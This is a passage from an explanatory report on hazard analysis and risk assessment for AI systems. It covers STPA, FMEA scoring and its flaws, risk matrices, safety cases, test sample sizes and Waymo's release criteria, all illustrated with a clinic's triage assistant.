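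Earlier work concentrated on systems in operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, most of them about vehicles, ships or robots. Only two modelled the development of the system as well as its use. This is a serious omission for machine learning, because data collected years earlier may cause a wrong label.

Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the method needs to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written rules. PHASE argues that the four steps still apply with some adjustments. Analysts draw their boundaries around data and development choices, because developers control these but do not control exactly what a model learns. They also look for scenarios in which retraining or a new use has made the old safeguards inadequate. The argument is plausible, but it is based on three cases.

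### Comparisons with other methods

Engineers in other industries have compared STPA with older techniques. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric vertical take-off aircraft, cites a comparison of STPA and bow-tie analysis on an automated water quality system. (A bow-tie diagram shows an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other.) The study also cites an evaluation of STPA for aviation and several schemes for ranking unsafe control actions. The number of schemes suggests that STPA often produces more findings than analysts can handle.

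A pilot at Google gives some idea of how much work STPA takes and how useful it can be. According to Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If they spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which is little for that benefit if the estimate is right. But it is easier to recognise a defect as important once it has caused an incident, and John Thomas, who co-wrote Google's account of the pilot, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. No second team looked for the same defects with another method.

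Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA over FMEA and fault trees on theoretical grounds. Fault trees, for example, assume an identifiable event that sets off the accident, and there may be none when people gradually lose control of a system. This is a good reason to try STPA, but it does not show that analysts find more hazards with it. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results.

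A convincing trial would give comparable teams the same product and the same number of hours, have some use STPA and others FMEA or a checklist, and count how many of the problems that later occurred each team had predicted. The text-to-image study kept the hours roughly equal but had one lead analyst and no later problems to check against. Until someone runs such a trial on AI products, the best argument for STPA is the kind of problem it helps analysts find, such as late requirements and missing feedback, and the number of findings is a much weaker argument.

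### Language models as analysts

Few AI companies employ people who know STPA. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn it within a few weeks; a machine learning engineer would presumably need longer. Much of the work is also repetitive, so it is tempting to give it to a language model. According to Qi and colleagues, the first attempt to do this used ChatGPT and was published as *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023).

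Tetteh and colleagues have since built a tool in which a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates an empty field for each way that each control action could be unsafe. The model must fill every field with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The clinic would have 20 fields, four for each control action. If the model leaves out a control action, the software does not create any fields for it.

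In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Someone has to read them all, and some may be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues warn that without safeguards such tools cite safety standards that do not exist, write requirements too vague to test ("the system should be safe") and keep no record of how they reached a result. Their tool checks for several of these faults. If errors remain, it produces a PDF or e-mails the report only after an engineer gives a written reason, which the tool stores.

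The tool's results depend on the choice of model. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 18 of 21 principles for sound analysis and all eight principles for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three respectively. The researchers report that an apparent jump in one score vanished when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings. The scores measure whether the output covers the principles, and an analysis could cover them all and still miss the most important hazard.

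The clinic could have people who know its routines choose the losses and draw the control structure, since a model has no access to details such as the nurses' habit of consulting a particular receptionist. The model would then propose entries for the 20 fields, and an analyst would check each one against what happens on the ward.

### Where in a project the analysis pays most

STPA is most useful before an organisation commits to a design. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes the usual argument that early analysis avoids expensive changes later. The clinic has a more specific reason to start early. It needs the supplier's help to lock the software to an approved version and to redirect the alarms, and it can negotiate both most easily before it signs the contract. Rismani and colleagues also advise starting STPA before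 FMEA, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system work together than to change a single part.

The first step is useful even earlier, when the board decides whether to fund the project, because the board bases its acceptance criteria on a list of losses and hazards. Like other safety analyses, STPA does not determine whether the system should exist at all. If some patients object to any program reading messages about their health, the board has to weigh that objection itself. But if the analysis finds a hazard that no controller could stop in time, the board should not fund the project in that form.

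A small organisation may find the whole procedure too much work. Mylius suggests concentrating on the most important loss, although the analysts still need a detailed control structure. The text-to-image study suggests that a simple analysis of one stage takes a day or two, once the analysts have gathered their information. The clinic should choose the daily use stage, because it can change its own staffing and procedures without waiting for the supplier.

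The control structure remains useful after release. When the supplier announces an update, the analysts can look up which control actions the update affects and repeat the third and fourth steps for those alone. They should do the same when staffing changes. If the clinic cuts the nurses on the urgent queue from two to one, the assistant's false alarms become more dangerous even though its software has not changed.

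## Analysing failures and scoring risks (FMEA and risk matrices)

An overflowing queue can endanger the clinic's patients even when every part of the system works. But parts also fail, and the staff need to know what happens when the assistant mislabels a message or drafts a bad reply. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) examines such failures one at a time and scores them, so that a team with limited time can decide which to tackle first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a 1949 American military standard and says Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

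### The seven steps

Rismani and colleagues showed the practitioners they interviewed in 2022 a version with seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process. The clinic's assistant labels messages and drafts replies.
2. For each function, list the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
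4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs, again from 1 to 10.
5. Find out which existing controls would reveal the failure in time, and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores. The result is the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000.
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers.

Each action needs a responsible person and a due date. Once the action is complete, the team scores the failure again. An FMEA can have hundreds of lines, and most teams run out of time or money before they reach the end, so the order in which they address the failures matters.

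By convention, a high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect, but people often reverse the scale. Rismani and colleagues do so, as does one sentence in Barsalou's paper, although Barsalou's examples follow the convention. A team that reversed the scale and still multiplied the scores would prioritise failures that are easy to detect. The form should therefore state whether a high score means easy or hard to detect.

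### Two failures at the clinic

| | Wrong label | Confusing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Sort messages into two queues | Draft a reply |
| Failure mode | An urgent message goes into the routine queue | The draft is hard to understand |
| Effect | A patient having a heart attack waits for help | The patient phones to ask what the reply means |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Cause | The patient describes the symptoms in unusual words | The assistant copies medical terms from the patient's record |
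| Occurrence | 3 | 7 |
| Existing control | Nurses check the routine queue every two hours | A nurse reads each draft before sending it |
| Detection | 3 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 |

A team that worked down the list would improve the wording of the drafts before addressing missed heart attacks. The wrong label scores three times as high for severity, but the confusing draft scores 2.3 times as high for occurrence and 1.3 times as high for detection. Because the formula gives the three scores equal weight, these two differences together slightly outweigh the difference in severity.

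Another problem with the scores, besides their equal weights, is that they are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad. The clinic could just as correctly number the ten levels by doubling, from 1, 2 and 4 up to 512. The levels would stay in the same order, but the wrong label would now score 4,096 and the confusing draft 2,048, which reverses their ranking even though nothing else at the clinic has changed. Multiplication makes sense for quantities such as injuries per year, where twice the number means twice as much.

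Small disagreements can also reverse the ranking. If one nurse persuades the team to score detection of the wrong label as 4 instead of 3, that failure's number rises from 81 to 108. Some teams leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence. This puts the wrong label ahead, 27 to 21, but it ignores whether anyone would notice the failure and still multiplies ordinal scores.

Some customers in the car industry require suppliers to reduce every risk priority number (RPN) above a fixed threshold. Barsalou advises against this. Acceptance criteria should be fixed in advance, but they should be based on something measurable, such as missed messages per hundred. A team one point over an RPN threshold can persuade itself that a lower detection score is justified.

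Scoring also gives the team little help in reducing severity. Better prevention lowers the occurrence score and better checks lower the detection score, but neither makes a heart attack less dangerous. To lower severity, the team usually has to change the concept. Barsalou cites a university that used FMEA to plan new housing and gave expensive renovation a severity of 7. The planners switched to interior rooms whose layout the university could easily alter, and the severity fell to 3. Similarly, the clinic could show an emergency number and a short list of danger signs before a patient starts typing. If the man with pressure in his chest then calls an ambulance instead of writing, the assistant's ability to label his message correctly matters much less.

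### Action Priority

In 2019 two car industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Suppliers to both North American and European manufacturers had previously used two sets of tables to rate failures, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The handbook's last step, documentation, is new and links technical risks to the project's milestones, which brings the findings into management's decisions. AIAG (2019) also announced a new chapter on monitoring and system response.

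The handbook replaces the risk priority number with Action Priority. Instead of multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection, the team looks them up in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least. If the priority is high, the team must make an improvement or write down a strong reason why the present controls are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team may leave things as they are.

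Barsalou gives two failures that both have a risk priority number of 120. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 2, which means that it threatens someone's life but the controls would very probably catch it. The second has a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 10, which means that customers would barely notice it and an inspector would be unlikely to notice it either. The first gets a high Action Priority and the second gets a low one.

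The tables are only of limited help to the clinic because they give both of its failures low priority. The wrong label no longer ranks behind the confusing draft, but the team may ignore both. The priorities depend on the occurrence and detection scores being accurate, and those scores imply that a missed emergency is fairly rare and that the nurses usually find it. If the occurrence score rises from 3 to 4, the priority jumps from low to high. If the detection score instead worsens from 3 to 5, the priority becomes medium, and at 7 it becomes high.

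A detection score of 7 is realistic during a flu outbreak, when nurses are likely to skip the two-hourly checks. FMEA tends to overlook this combination because it considers failures one at a time, and Barsalou lists failures that require several simultaneous events as a known weakness of the method. The clinic should score the row twice, once for a normal week and once for an outbreak, and act on the worse result.

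To find out whether the new tables save work, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. A team that acts on risk priority numbers of 100 or more would have had to address 5,141 of them, while only 3,199 had a high Action Priority. Adding the medium ones brought the total to roughly 5,300, so a company that acts on both saves no work. However, 249 of the high-priority combinations had risk priority numbers below 100, and a team using that threshold would have missed them. Scores in a real FMEA are not random, so the proportions would differ.

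### FMEA for AI systems

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for internal AI audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Auditors begin an FMEA while they are still mapping the system and the people involved, and use it to decide which risks to test first. The proposal helped bring FMEA to AI developers' attention. Rismani and colleagues cite it along with later work that used FMEA to look for unfair treatment and "social failure modes". They also cite Raji's observation that rapid, piecemeal assessment makes it hard to foresee how risks relate to the parts of a system.

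The practitioners interviewed in 2022 found it easy to name failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that their lists were complete. They had more trouble with the first step, listing functions. An engineer can list the functions of a car tyre, but one research scientist said of large models that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants suggested listing either the product's functions or the steps of its development, from data collection to deployment. The later text-to-image study similarly divided its analysis by stage. Practitioners also asked whether the severity score should describe harm to the company or to the user. The clinic has to score harm to the patient, for the same reasons that apply to ISO 31000.

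CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, now recommends FMEA as one method for assessing AI risks. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* warns that ratings may be subjective, that organisations often assess a system only once, and that assessment can divert attention and money from fixing problems. It recommends basing scores on concrete measurements where possible. None of this work shows that products developed with FMEA hurt fewer people. FMEA is useful for making a team think through each function, but its calculated scores are a poor basis for deciding what may go ahead.

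### The British toolkit's risk score

Many organisations skip FMEA and use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, which gives a maximum of 25. The five likelihood scores stand, in order, for probabilities of under 5 per cent, 5 to 20, 20 to 50, 50 to 80 and over 80 per cent.

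The lowest likelihood band is very wide. A catastrophe with a 4 per cent chance scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does one with a chance of one in a million, although the first is 40,000 times as likely. Both rank below a moderate loss with a 6 per cent chance, which scores 2 × 3 = 6. In the toolkit's impact table, a moderate financial loss is at most £200,000 and a catastrophic one is over £1 million. The matrix can therefore rank an average loss of at most £12,000 (6 per cent of £200,000) above one of more than £40,000 (4 per cent of £1 million).

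The bands also have no time period. A risk of 4 per cent a year is "rare", but over ten years the chance is about one in three.

The impact scale is even worse for the clinic, because it has no entry for injury or death, although risks to people are one of the toolkit's categories. This is a strange omission in guidance for public services. The scale does cover delays in access to a service, but a delay of one to four hours counts as "minor", so a heart attack message left in the routine queue until the next check could be given an impact score of 2. The toolkit tells teams to consult experts about impacts they cannot quantify, and a sensible team would add its own line for injuries.

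### Cox's critique

The faults of the toolkit's matrix are not peculiar to it. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set out four limitations of matrices in general:

- Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can get the same rating.
- A matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, its ratings can be "worse than useless".
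- The categories do not tell managers how to divide money among safety measures.
- Users have to interpret the categories, and two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

The second result is the most surprising. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the small matrix Cox used to demonstrate it. Frequency and severity are each either low or high. The risk is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is low and the other is high.

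Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated "medium", and its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Another with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated "low", but its risk is 0.14, four times as great. Under these assumptions, every low hazard is at least as risky as every medium one. A manager who used the matrix to pick the greater risk from a low and a medium hazard would therefore choose wrongly, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

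This pattern is common in practice, because organisations have usually worked to make their most serious accidents rare. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions, using figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the medium risks above the low ones for the real infections. It reversed this order only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. Cox's other complaint held for the real data, since the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

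The test covered one field, and the researchers had to assign the severities by judgement, so it cannot show how often matrices give misleading ratings in other fields. But a thousandfold spread within "low" is reason enough to distrust a rule that lets everything rated low proceed.

### The case for keeping matrices

People who defend matrices seldom claim that the numbers are accurate. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent and prompts a robust discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. If a nurse scores the likelihood of a missed emergency as 4 and the supplier's engineer scores it as 1, they will have to explain their scores, and the clinic may learn that the engineer did not know about the flu outbreak problem.

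The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* takes a similar position. It recommends using a matrix to screen risks roughly early in a project, and later to decide which level of management should review a risk. It advises against using one to check whether a numerical target has been met, or as the only method for a complex or very serious hazard.

The ministry's guidance also describes how teams can distort scores, intentionally or not. Suppose the clinic adds death to the toolkit's top impact level and estimates a 12 per cent chance that a missed emergency will kill someone this year. The score is 2 × 5 = 10. If the team instead lists heart attacks, strokes and infections as separate risks of about 4 per cent each, each scores 5, half the original score, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Experts who know where the boundaries lie may also lean towards estimates that attract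 less scrutiny. It helps if they give their estimates before they see the matrix, and if someone outside the project decides how to group the accidents.

Matrices are also harder to understand than their defenders suggest. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about imaginary flood risks. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix did not compare risks significantly better than people who read a short paragraph.

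The second experiment tested the labels. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one before. Participants correctly answered an average of 7.61 of 18 comparison questions with the usual labels of 1 to 5, and 10.39 with labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Like most members of a clinic's board, the participants were not risk managers. The labels are easy to change, but the new ones are accurate only if the levels really do rise by a factor of five, which is not true of the toolkit's likelihood bands.

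The experiments used the probability bands then in the UK's National Risk Register, the lowest of which was under 0.2 per cent. Those bands would at least separate a catastrophe with a 4 per cent chance of happening from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

### Alternatives to a single score

The easiest improvement is a **severity limit**, a one-sentence rule that a low likelihood cannot cancel out a very severe harm. Almost any organisation should have one. Car makers did before Action Priority, when a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever its risk priority number (Quality Digest, 2020). Under that rule, the clinic could not ignore the wrong label even if better controls reduced its number from 81 to 9, the lowest possible with a severity of 9. In healthcare, however, nearly every failure could kill someone in the worst case, so if the limit stopped the project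 each time, the clinic could never release anything. The limit works better as a rule about who must review the risk and who may accept it.

**Ranges** show how much the assessors know. The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix instead of a single point. Suppose the silent trial indicates that the assistant misses between 1 and 9 of every 1,000 urgent messages. With 14,600 urgent messages a year, it would miss about 15 to 130 emergencies. The whole range is below the board's limit of 1 in 100, so the board can go ahead without knowing the exact figure. If the range extended to 15 in 1,000, the board would need more evidence first. A range is worth the extra effort whenever an estimate is close to a limit.

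*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment, in which each estimate is a probability distribution. This is sound advice where there are data. Without data, a distribution is still a guess, but it requires assessors to state how uncertain they are.

A **fault tree** starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An urgent message stays unread in the routine queue if the assistant mislabels it and the nurses skip the next check. If the assistant mislabels 1 urgent message in 200 and nurses skip 1 check in 20, both failures affect 1 urgent message in 4,000, or between three and four a year. A second branch covers correctly labelled messages that wait too long in the urgent queue.

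The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of urgent messages arrive during flu outbreaks. The assistant then misses 1 in 50 of them because it mistakes dangerous infections for flu, and overworked nurses skip two in five of their checks. Outbreaks alone would leave 1 urgent message in 1,250 unread until a later check. That is more than three times the earlier total, even though the average failure rates of the assistant and the nurses over the year could be the same. A fault tree is worth drawing when an accident requires several safeguards to fail, because drawing it makes the team look for anything that could defeat them all at once.

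**Probabilistic risk assessment** combines many fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. Engineers use it to calculate how often to expect each type of accident. Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of Risk Assessment Matrixes*, names nuclear power, aviation, space travel, deep-sea exploration and hazardous chemicals as industries that work with such probabilities. The method needs specialists and reliable failure rates. A pump manufacturer can collect these rates over decades, but an AI developer may replace its model twice a year, and the old model's rates may not apply to the new one. The method makes sense for an AI system that controls a chemical plant, where most of the equipment has a known record and an accident could kill hundreds. The clinic would learn more by spending the money on a longer trial.

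### When nobody knows the likelihood

All these methods need at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is, and sometimes there is none. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that with some ethical and social concerns "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Choosing 50 per cent as a compromise would only hide the fact that the likelihood is unknown.

Suppose the clinic considers letting the assistant answer routine messages without a nurse reading the drafts. Some staff fear that patients will treat the replies as medical advice and stop seeing a doctor. Nobody has seen this happen with a similar product, and estimates of its likelihood in the coming year range from 10 to 90 per cent. The board can start by asking how likely the harm would have to be to change its decision. If having nurses read the drafts costs £60,000 a year and would prevent the harm entirely,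 and the board values the damage at £1 million, the reading pays for itself at any likelihood above 6 per cent. Even the lowest estimate is higher than that, so the nurses should keep reading the drafts, and the board doesn't need to settle the likelihood. The £1 million is a value judgement, which the board should make openly.

The answer is less clear if the nurses would prevent only half of the damage, because the break-even point rises to 12 per cent, which lies between the two estimates. The board can then compare how much it would regret each mistake. If it stops the reading and the harm occurs, it is £440,000 worse off than if it had kept the reading. If it keeps the reading and the harm never occurs, it has wasted £60,000. A cautious board would choose the smaller possible regret and keep the nurses. This rule ignores likelihood, so it would recommend the same precaution against a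 one-in-a-million danger. It is reasonable only when nobody can rule out a substantial chance of harm.

The board could also make the decision smaller by letting the assistant answer only questions about opening hours for three months, asking patients how they used the replies, and agreeing beforehand which answers would end the experiment. This works for harms that appear quickly and that the clinic can put right. If patients would suffer only years later, for instance because they had missed early signs of cancer, the board would learn almost nothing from three months without problems. It should then plan as if the likelihood were 90 per cent, and accept that it will sometimes turn down a product that would have been safe.

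## Deciding whether to release a system

When the clinic's board meets to decide on full use, it has a control diagram, a list of unsafe control actions, a table of scored failures and the results of two trials. It could approve all of these documents without learning whether the trials tested the hazards the analysts found.

The project manager can check this by tracing each hazard to a result. One hazard is that an urgent message lies unread for too long. One control measure is the alarm that now goes to the head of nursing. The test is the three months of limited use, in which the longest wait was 26 minutes, within the board's limit of 30. If the clinic had redirected the alarm only after limited use ended, there would be no result to show that the new arrangement works. The board should also disregard good results that relate to no hazard. For example, patients may find the drafted replies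 friendly, but this doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case. The people entitled to approve the release then examine it at a readiness review.

### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins (2025) recounts in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that safety cases developed in response to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Railways, nuclear plants, armed forces and medical device makers now use them.

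The claim is that a particular system is safe for a particular use. The evidence is test results, logs and analyses. The argument is the reasoning from this evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever else must be true for that reasoning to hold. The evidence makes the claim probable but can't prove it.

Hawkins's example is an insulin pump that is claimed to be "adequately safe for routine use". The terms of this claim must be defined first. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument then makes a separate claim for each hazard, which are blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Each claim is divided further until every part can be supported directly with evidence.

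Hawkins also recommends separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. At the clinic, checking the routine queue every two hours reduces a risk, whereas the qualifications of the nurse who judged the trial messages are only a reason to trust the trial. Mixing the two kinds of argument tends to produce long documents in which readers lose sight of the hazards.

### A safety case for the clinic's assistant

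The clinic's main claim is that version 3.2 of the assistant is acceptably safe for sorting patients' messages and drafting replies at any hour. "Acceptably safe" means it meets the criteria the board approved before the trials. Four smaller claims support the main claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant labels fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages as routine | It did so in samples large enough to make a higher rate unlikely | It missed 4 of 1,120 urgent messages in the silent trial and 3 of 900 in limited use | Future messages resemble these; the nurse judged them correctly |
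| Nurses find a mislabelled message within two hours | They check the routine queue, and the software alerts managers to a late check | Nurses made 118 of 120 checks on time in limited use | Nurses also keep up at night and during flu outbreaks |
| A nurse reads every message in the urgent queue within 30 minutes | There are few false alarms, and the head of nursing can assign more nurses | The longest wait in limited use was 26 minutes | The head of nursing has somebody to assign |
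| Nurses stop unsafe drafts before patients see them | A nurse reads each draft | In a drill, nurses stopped 58 of 60 unsafe drafts | Nurses read as carefully on an ordinary day |

The last column shows where the case is weak. The main claim covers any hour, but limited use took place on weekday mornings. The board can gather evidence from nights and weekends or narrow the claim to the hours for which it has evidence. The drill used only 60 drafts, too few to rule out that nurses let through as many as one unsafe draft in ten.

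### Confirmation bias and the recording of doubts

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they easily overlook signs that it isn't. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) defines this confirmation bias as the tendency to interpret information in a way that strengthens what one already believes. Nancy Leveson has made the same objection to safety cases, and Hawkins accepts it. He also accepts the related complaints that teams often write the case after they have finished the design, and that some treat it as paperwork, as the team that wrote the case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft did. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research which found that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

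The usual remedy is to make looking for doubts part of building the argument. Hawkins distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument for it is unsound. A log entry showing that an urgent message waited 50 minutes would refute the clinic's claim about the 30-minute limit. Limited use covered only weekday mornings. That doesn't refute the claim, but it means the evidence doesn't support it for Sunday nights. Hawkins has the people writing the argument look for both kinds of evidence each time they add a level to it, when they can still change the design.

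The team must then answer each doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies this approach to the most capable AI models, treats a case as incomplete until the team has refuted each doubt or accepted it as residual. For example, the clinic could test the doubt about its drill by repeating the exercise without warning the nurses. It can't refute the doubt about flu outbreaks before the next outbreak, so the board must decide whether to accept that doubt.

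Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, sets aside space in its safety case for doubts about the argument. The company's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a table with columns for the argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. In the counter-argument column, the writers must state alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them. Waymo has the case written by people other than those who developed or run the safety tests.

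*Assurance 2.0* also describes a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. The clinic's safety nurse could write one, and if it were more convincing than the project manager's case, the board would have good reason to delay the release. Reviewers can also be too cautious. *Assurance 2.0* warns of safety cases made too long by unnecessary evidence and of reviewers who reject good systems.

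It is uncertain how much safety cases improve safety. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no rigorous research on whether they are a better use of money and effort than other safety work. The main study they discuss relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. All three work at York, whose researchers helped to found the field, so they had little reason to play down the evidence. They add that nobody has answered this question for most other safety activities either. For the clinic, a case of two or three pages is probably worth the effort because it exposes gaps such as the missing evidence on nights, but a 300-page case that the board doesn't read would be a waste.

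### How many test cases are enough

As the discussion of the EU AI Act showed, if the assistant were tested on 299 urgent messages and missed none, the board could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure for pass-fail tests in industry.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula. If *n* independent cases produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A good approximation is 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. For 299 cases, both come to about 1 per cent.

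A test that allows no misses will often reject a good assistant. Suppose the clinic wants to allow two. It needs enough cases that an assistant with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing two or fewer. The chance is the sum of three terms:

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n*−1) + [*n*(*n*−1)/2] × 0.01² × 0.99^(*n*−2)

With 628 cases, the chances of no miss, one miss and two misses are 0.002, 0.011 and 0.036, which add up to just under 0.05. With 627 cases, the total is just over 0.05, so the clinic needs about 630 urgent messages.

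| Misses allowed | Urgent cases | Days of messages at the clinic | Chance of passing if the assistant misses 1 in 500 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 8 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 12 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 16 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 (the silent trial) | 1,120 | 28 | 97% | 51% |

Under all four tests, an assistant that misses 1 in 100 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The main effect of allowing no misses is to fail good assistants more often. A supplier confident in its product should therefore prefer a longer test.

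Small groups of patients need their own calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. About 112 of the urgent messages in the silent trial were in Polish. Even if the assistant had caught them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been 2.6 per cent, which is above the receptionists' error rate of 2 per cent. To bring the limit below 2 per cent, the clinic would have needed 149 urgent Polish messages without a miss, which is more than five weeks' worth. The assistant missed 3 of the 202 urgent Polish messages in the two trials. That is 1.5 per cent, which is below the receptionists' rate, but the true rate could be almost 4 per cent.

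### What can invalidate the result

A supplier could easily assemble 299 textbook descriptions of heart attacks, but an assistant that recognised them all might still miss a heart attack in a man who writes about a sore arm. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. In urgent cases, the model repeatedly failed to recommend sufficiently urgent action. Its answers were plausible and fluent, so assessors who checked only those qualities could easily have missed the problem.

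Real messages are better, but they need to come from patients like those the system will serve. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* evaluates AI on messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. These patients may describe illness differently from those whose messages a supplier already has. The clinic avoided this problem by using every message it received for four weeks, although there was no flu outbreak during that time.

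The cases must also be independent. If the 299 messages come from 100 patients who each wrote about three times in much the same words, the assistant may get all three of a patient's messages right or all three wrong. The clinic then has closer to 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent instead of 1.

An urgent message that nobody recognises as urgent won't be counted as a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report finding none. Suppose a doctor rechecks 500 messages that the nurse judged routine and finds no urgent ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.6 per cent of the messages she judges routine could still be urgent. At the clinic, that would be almost 12 a day on top of the known 40. If the assistant had also labelled those 12 routine, it would be missing nearly a quarter of all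 urgent messages. The clinic can get better evidence by checking which patients went to hospital in the days after a message that the nurse judged routine.

Finally, the team must not change the test after seeing the results, even in good faith. A team might plan for 299 cases without a miss, find one miss, and extend the test to 473 cases, for which the table allows one. If it finds a second miss, it extends the test to 628. Each rule is valid if the team chooses it beforehand. But extending the test this way gives an assistant that misses 1 in 100 three opportunities to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 9 per cent. Repeating the 299-case test with fresh messages until the assistant passes is worse, because five attempts would give it a 22 per cent chance. Before it starts, the clinic should write down how many cases it will test, how many misses it will allow and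 how many attempts it will make. It should then report every attempt.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the fullest account by an AI developer of how it approves a release. According to Waymo (2020), the company holds a readiness review before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the human operator or significantly expands the conditions in which its cars drive. If a car isn't ready, Waymo delays the step and works on the problems. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria the company uses.

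| Criterion | What the review examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with every cause whose risk exceeds the target |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and how dangerous any failures are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
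| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, especially near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often staff still discover new situations of this kind |
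| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have resolved known bugs, judging each by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low", and on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the cars in service and can suspend all or part of it |

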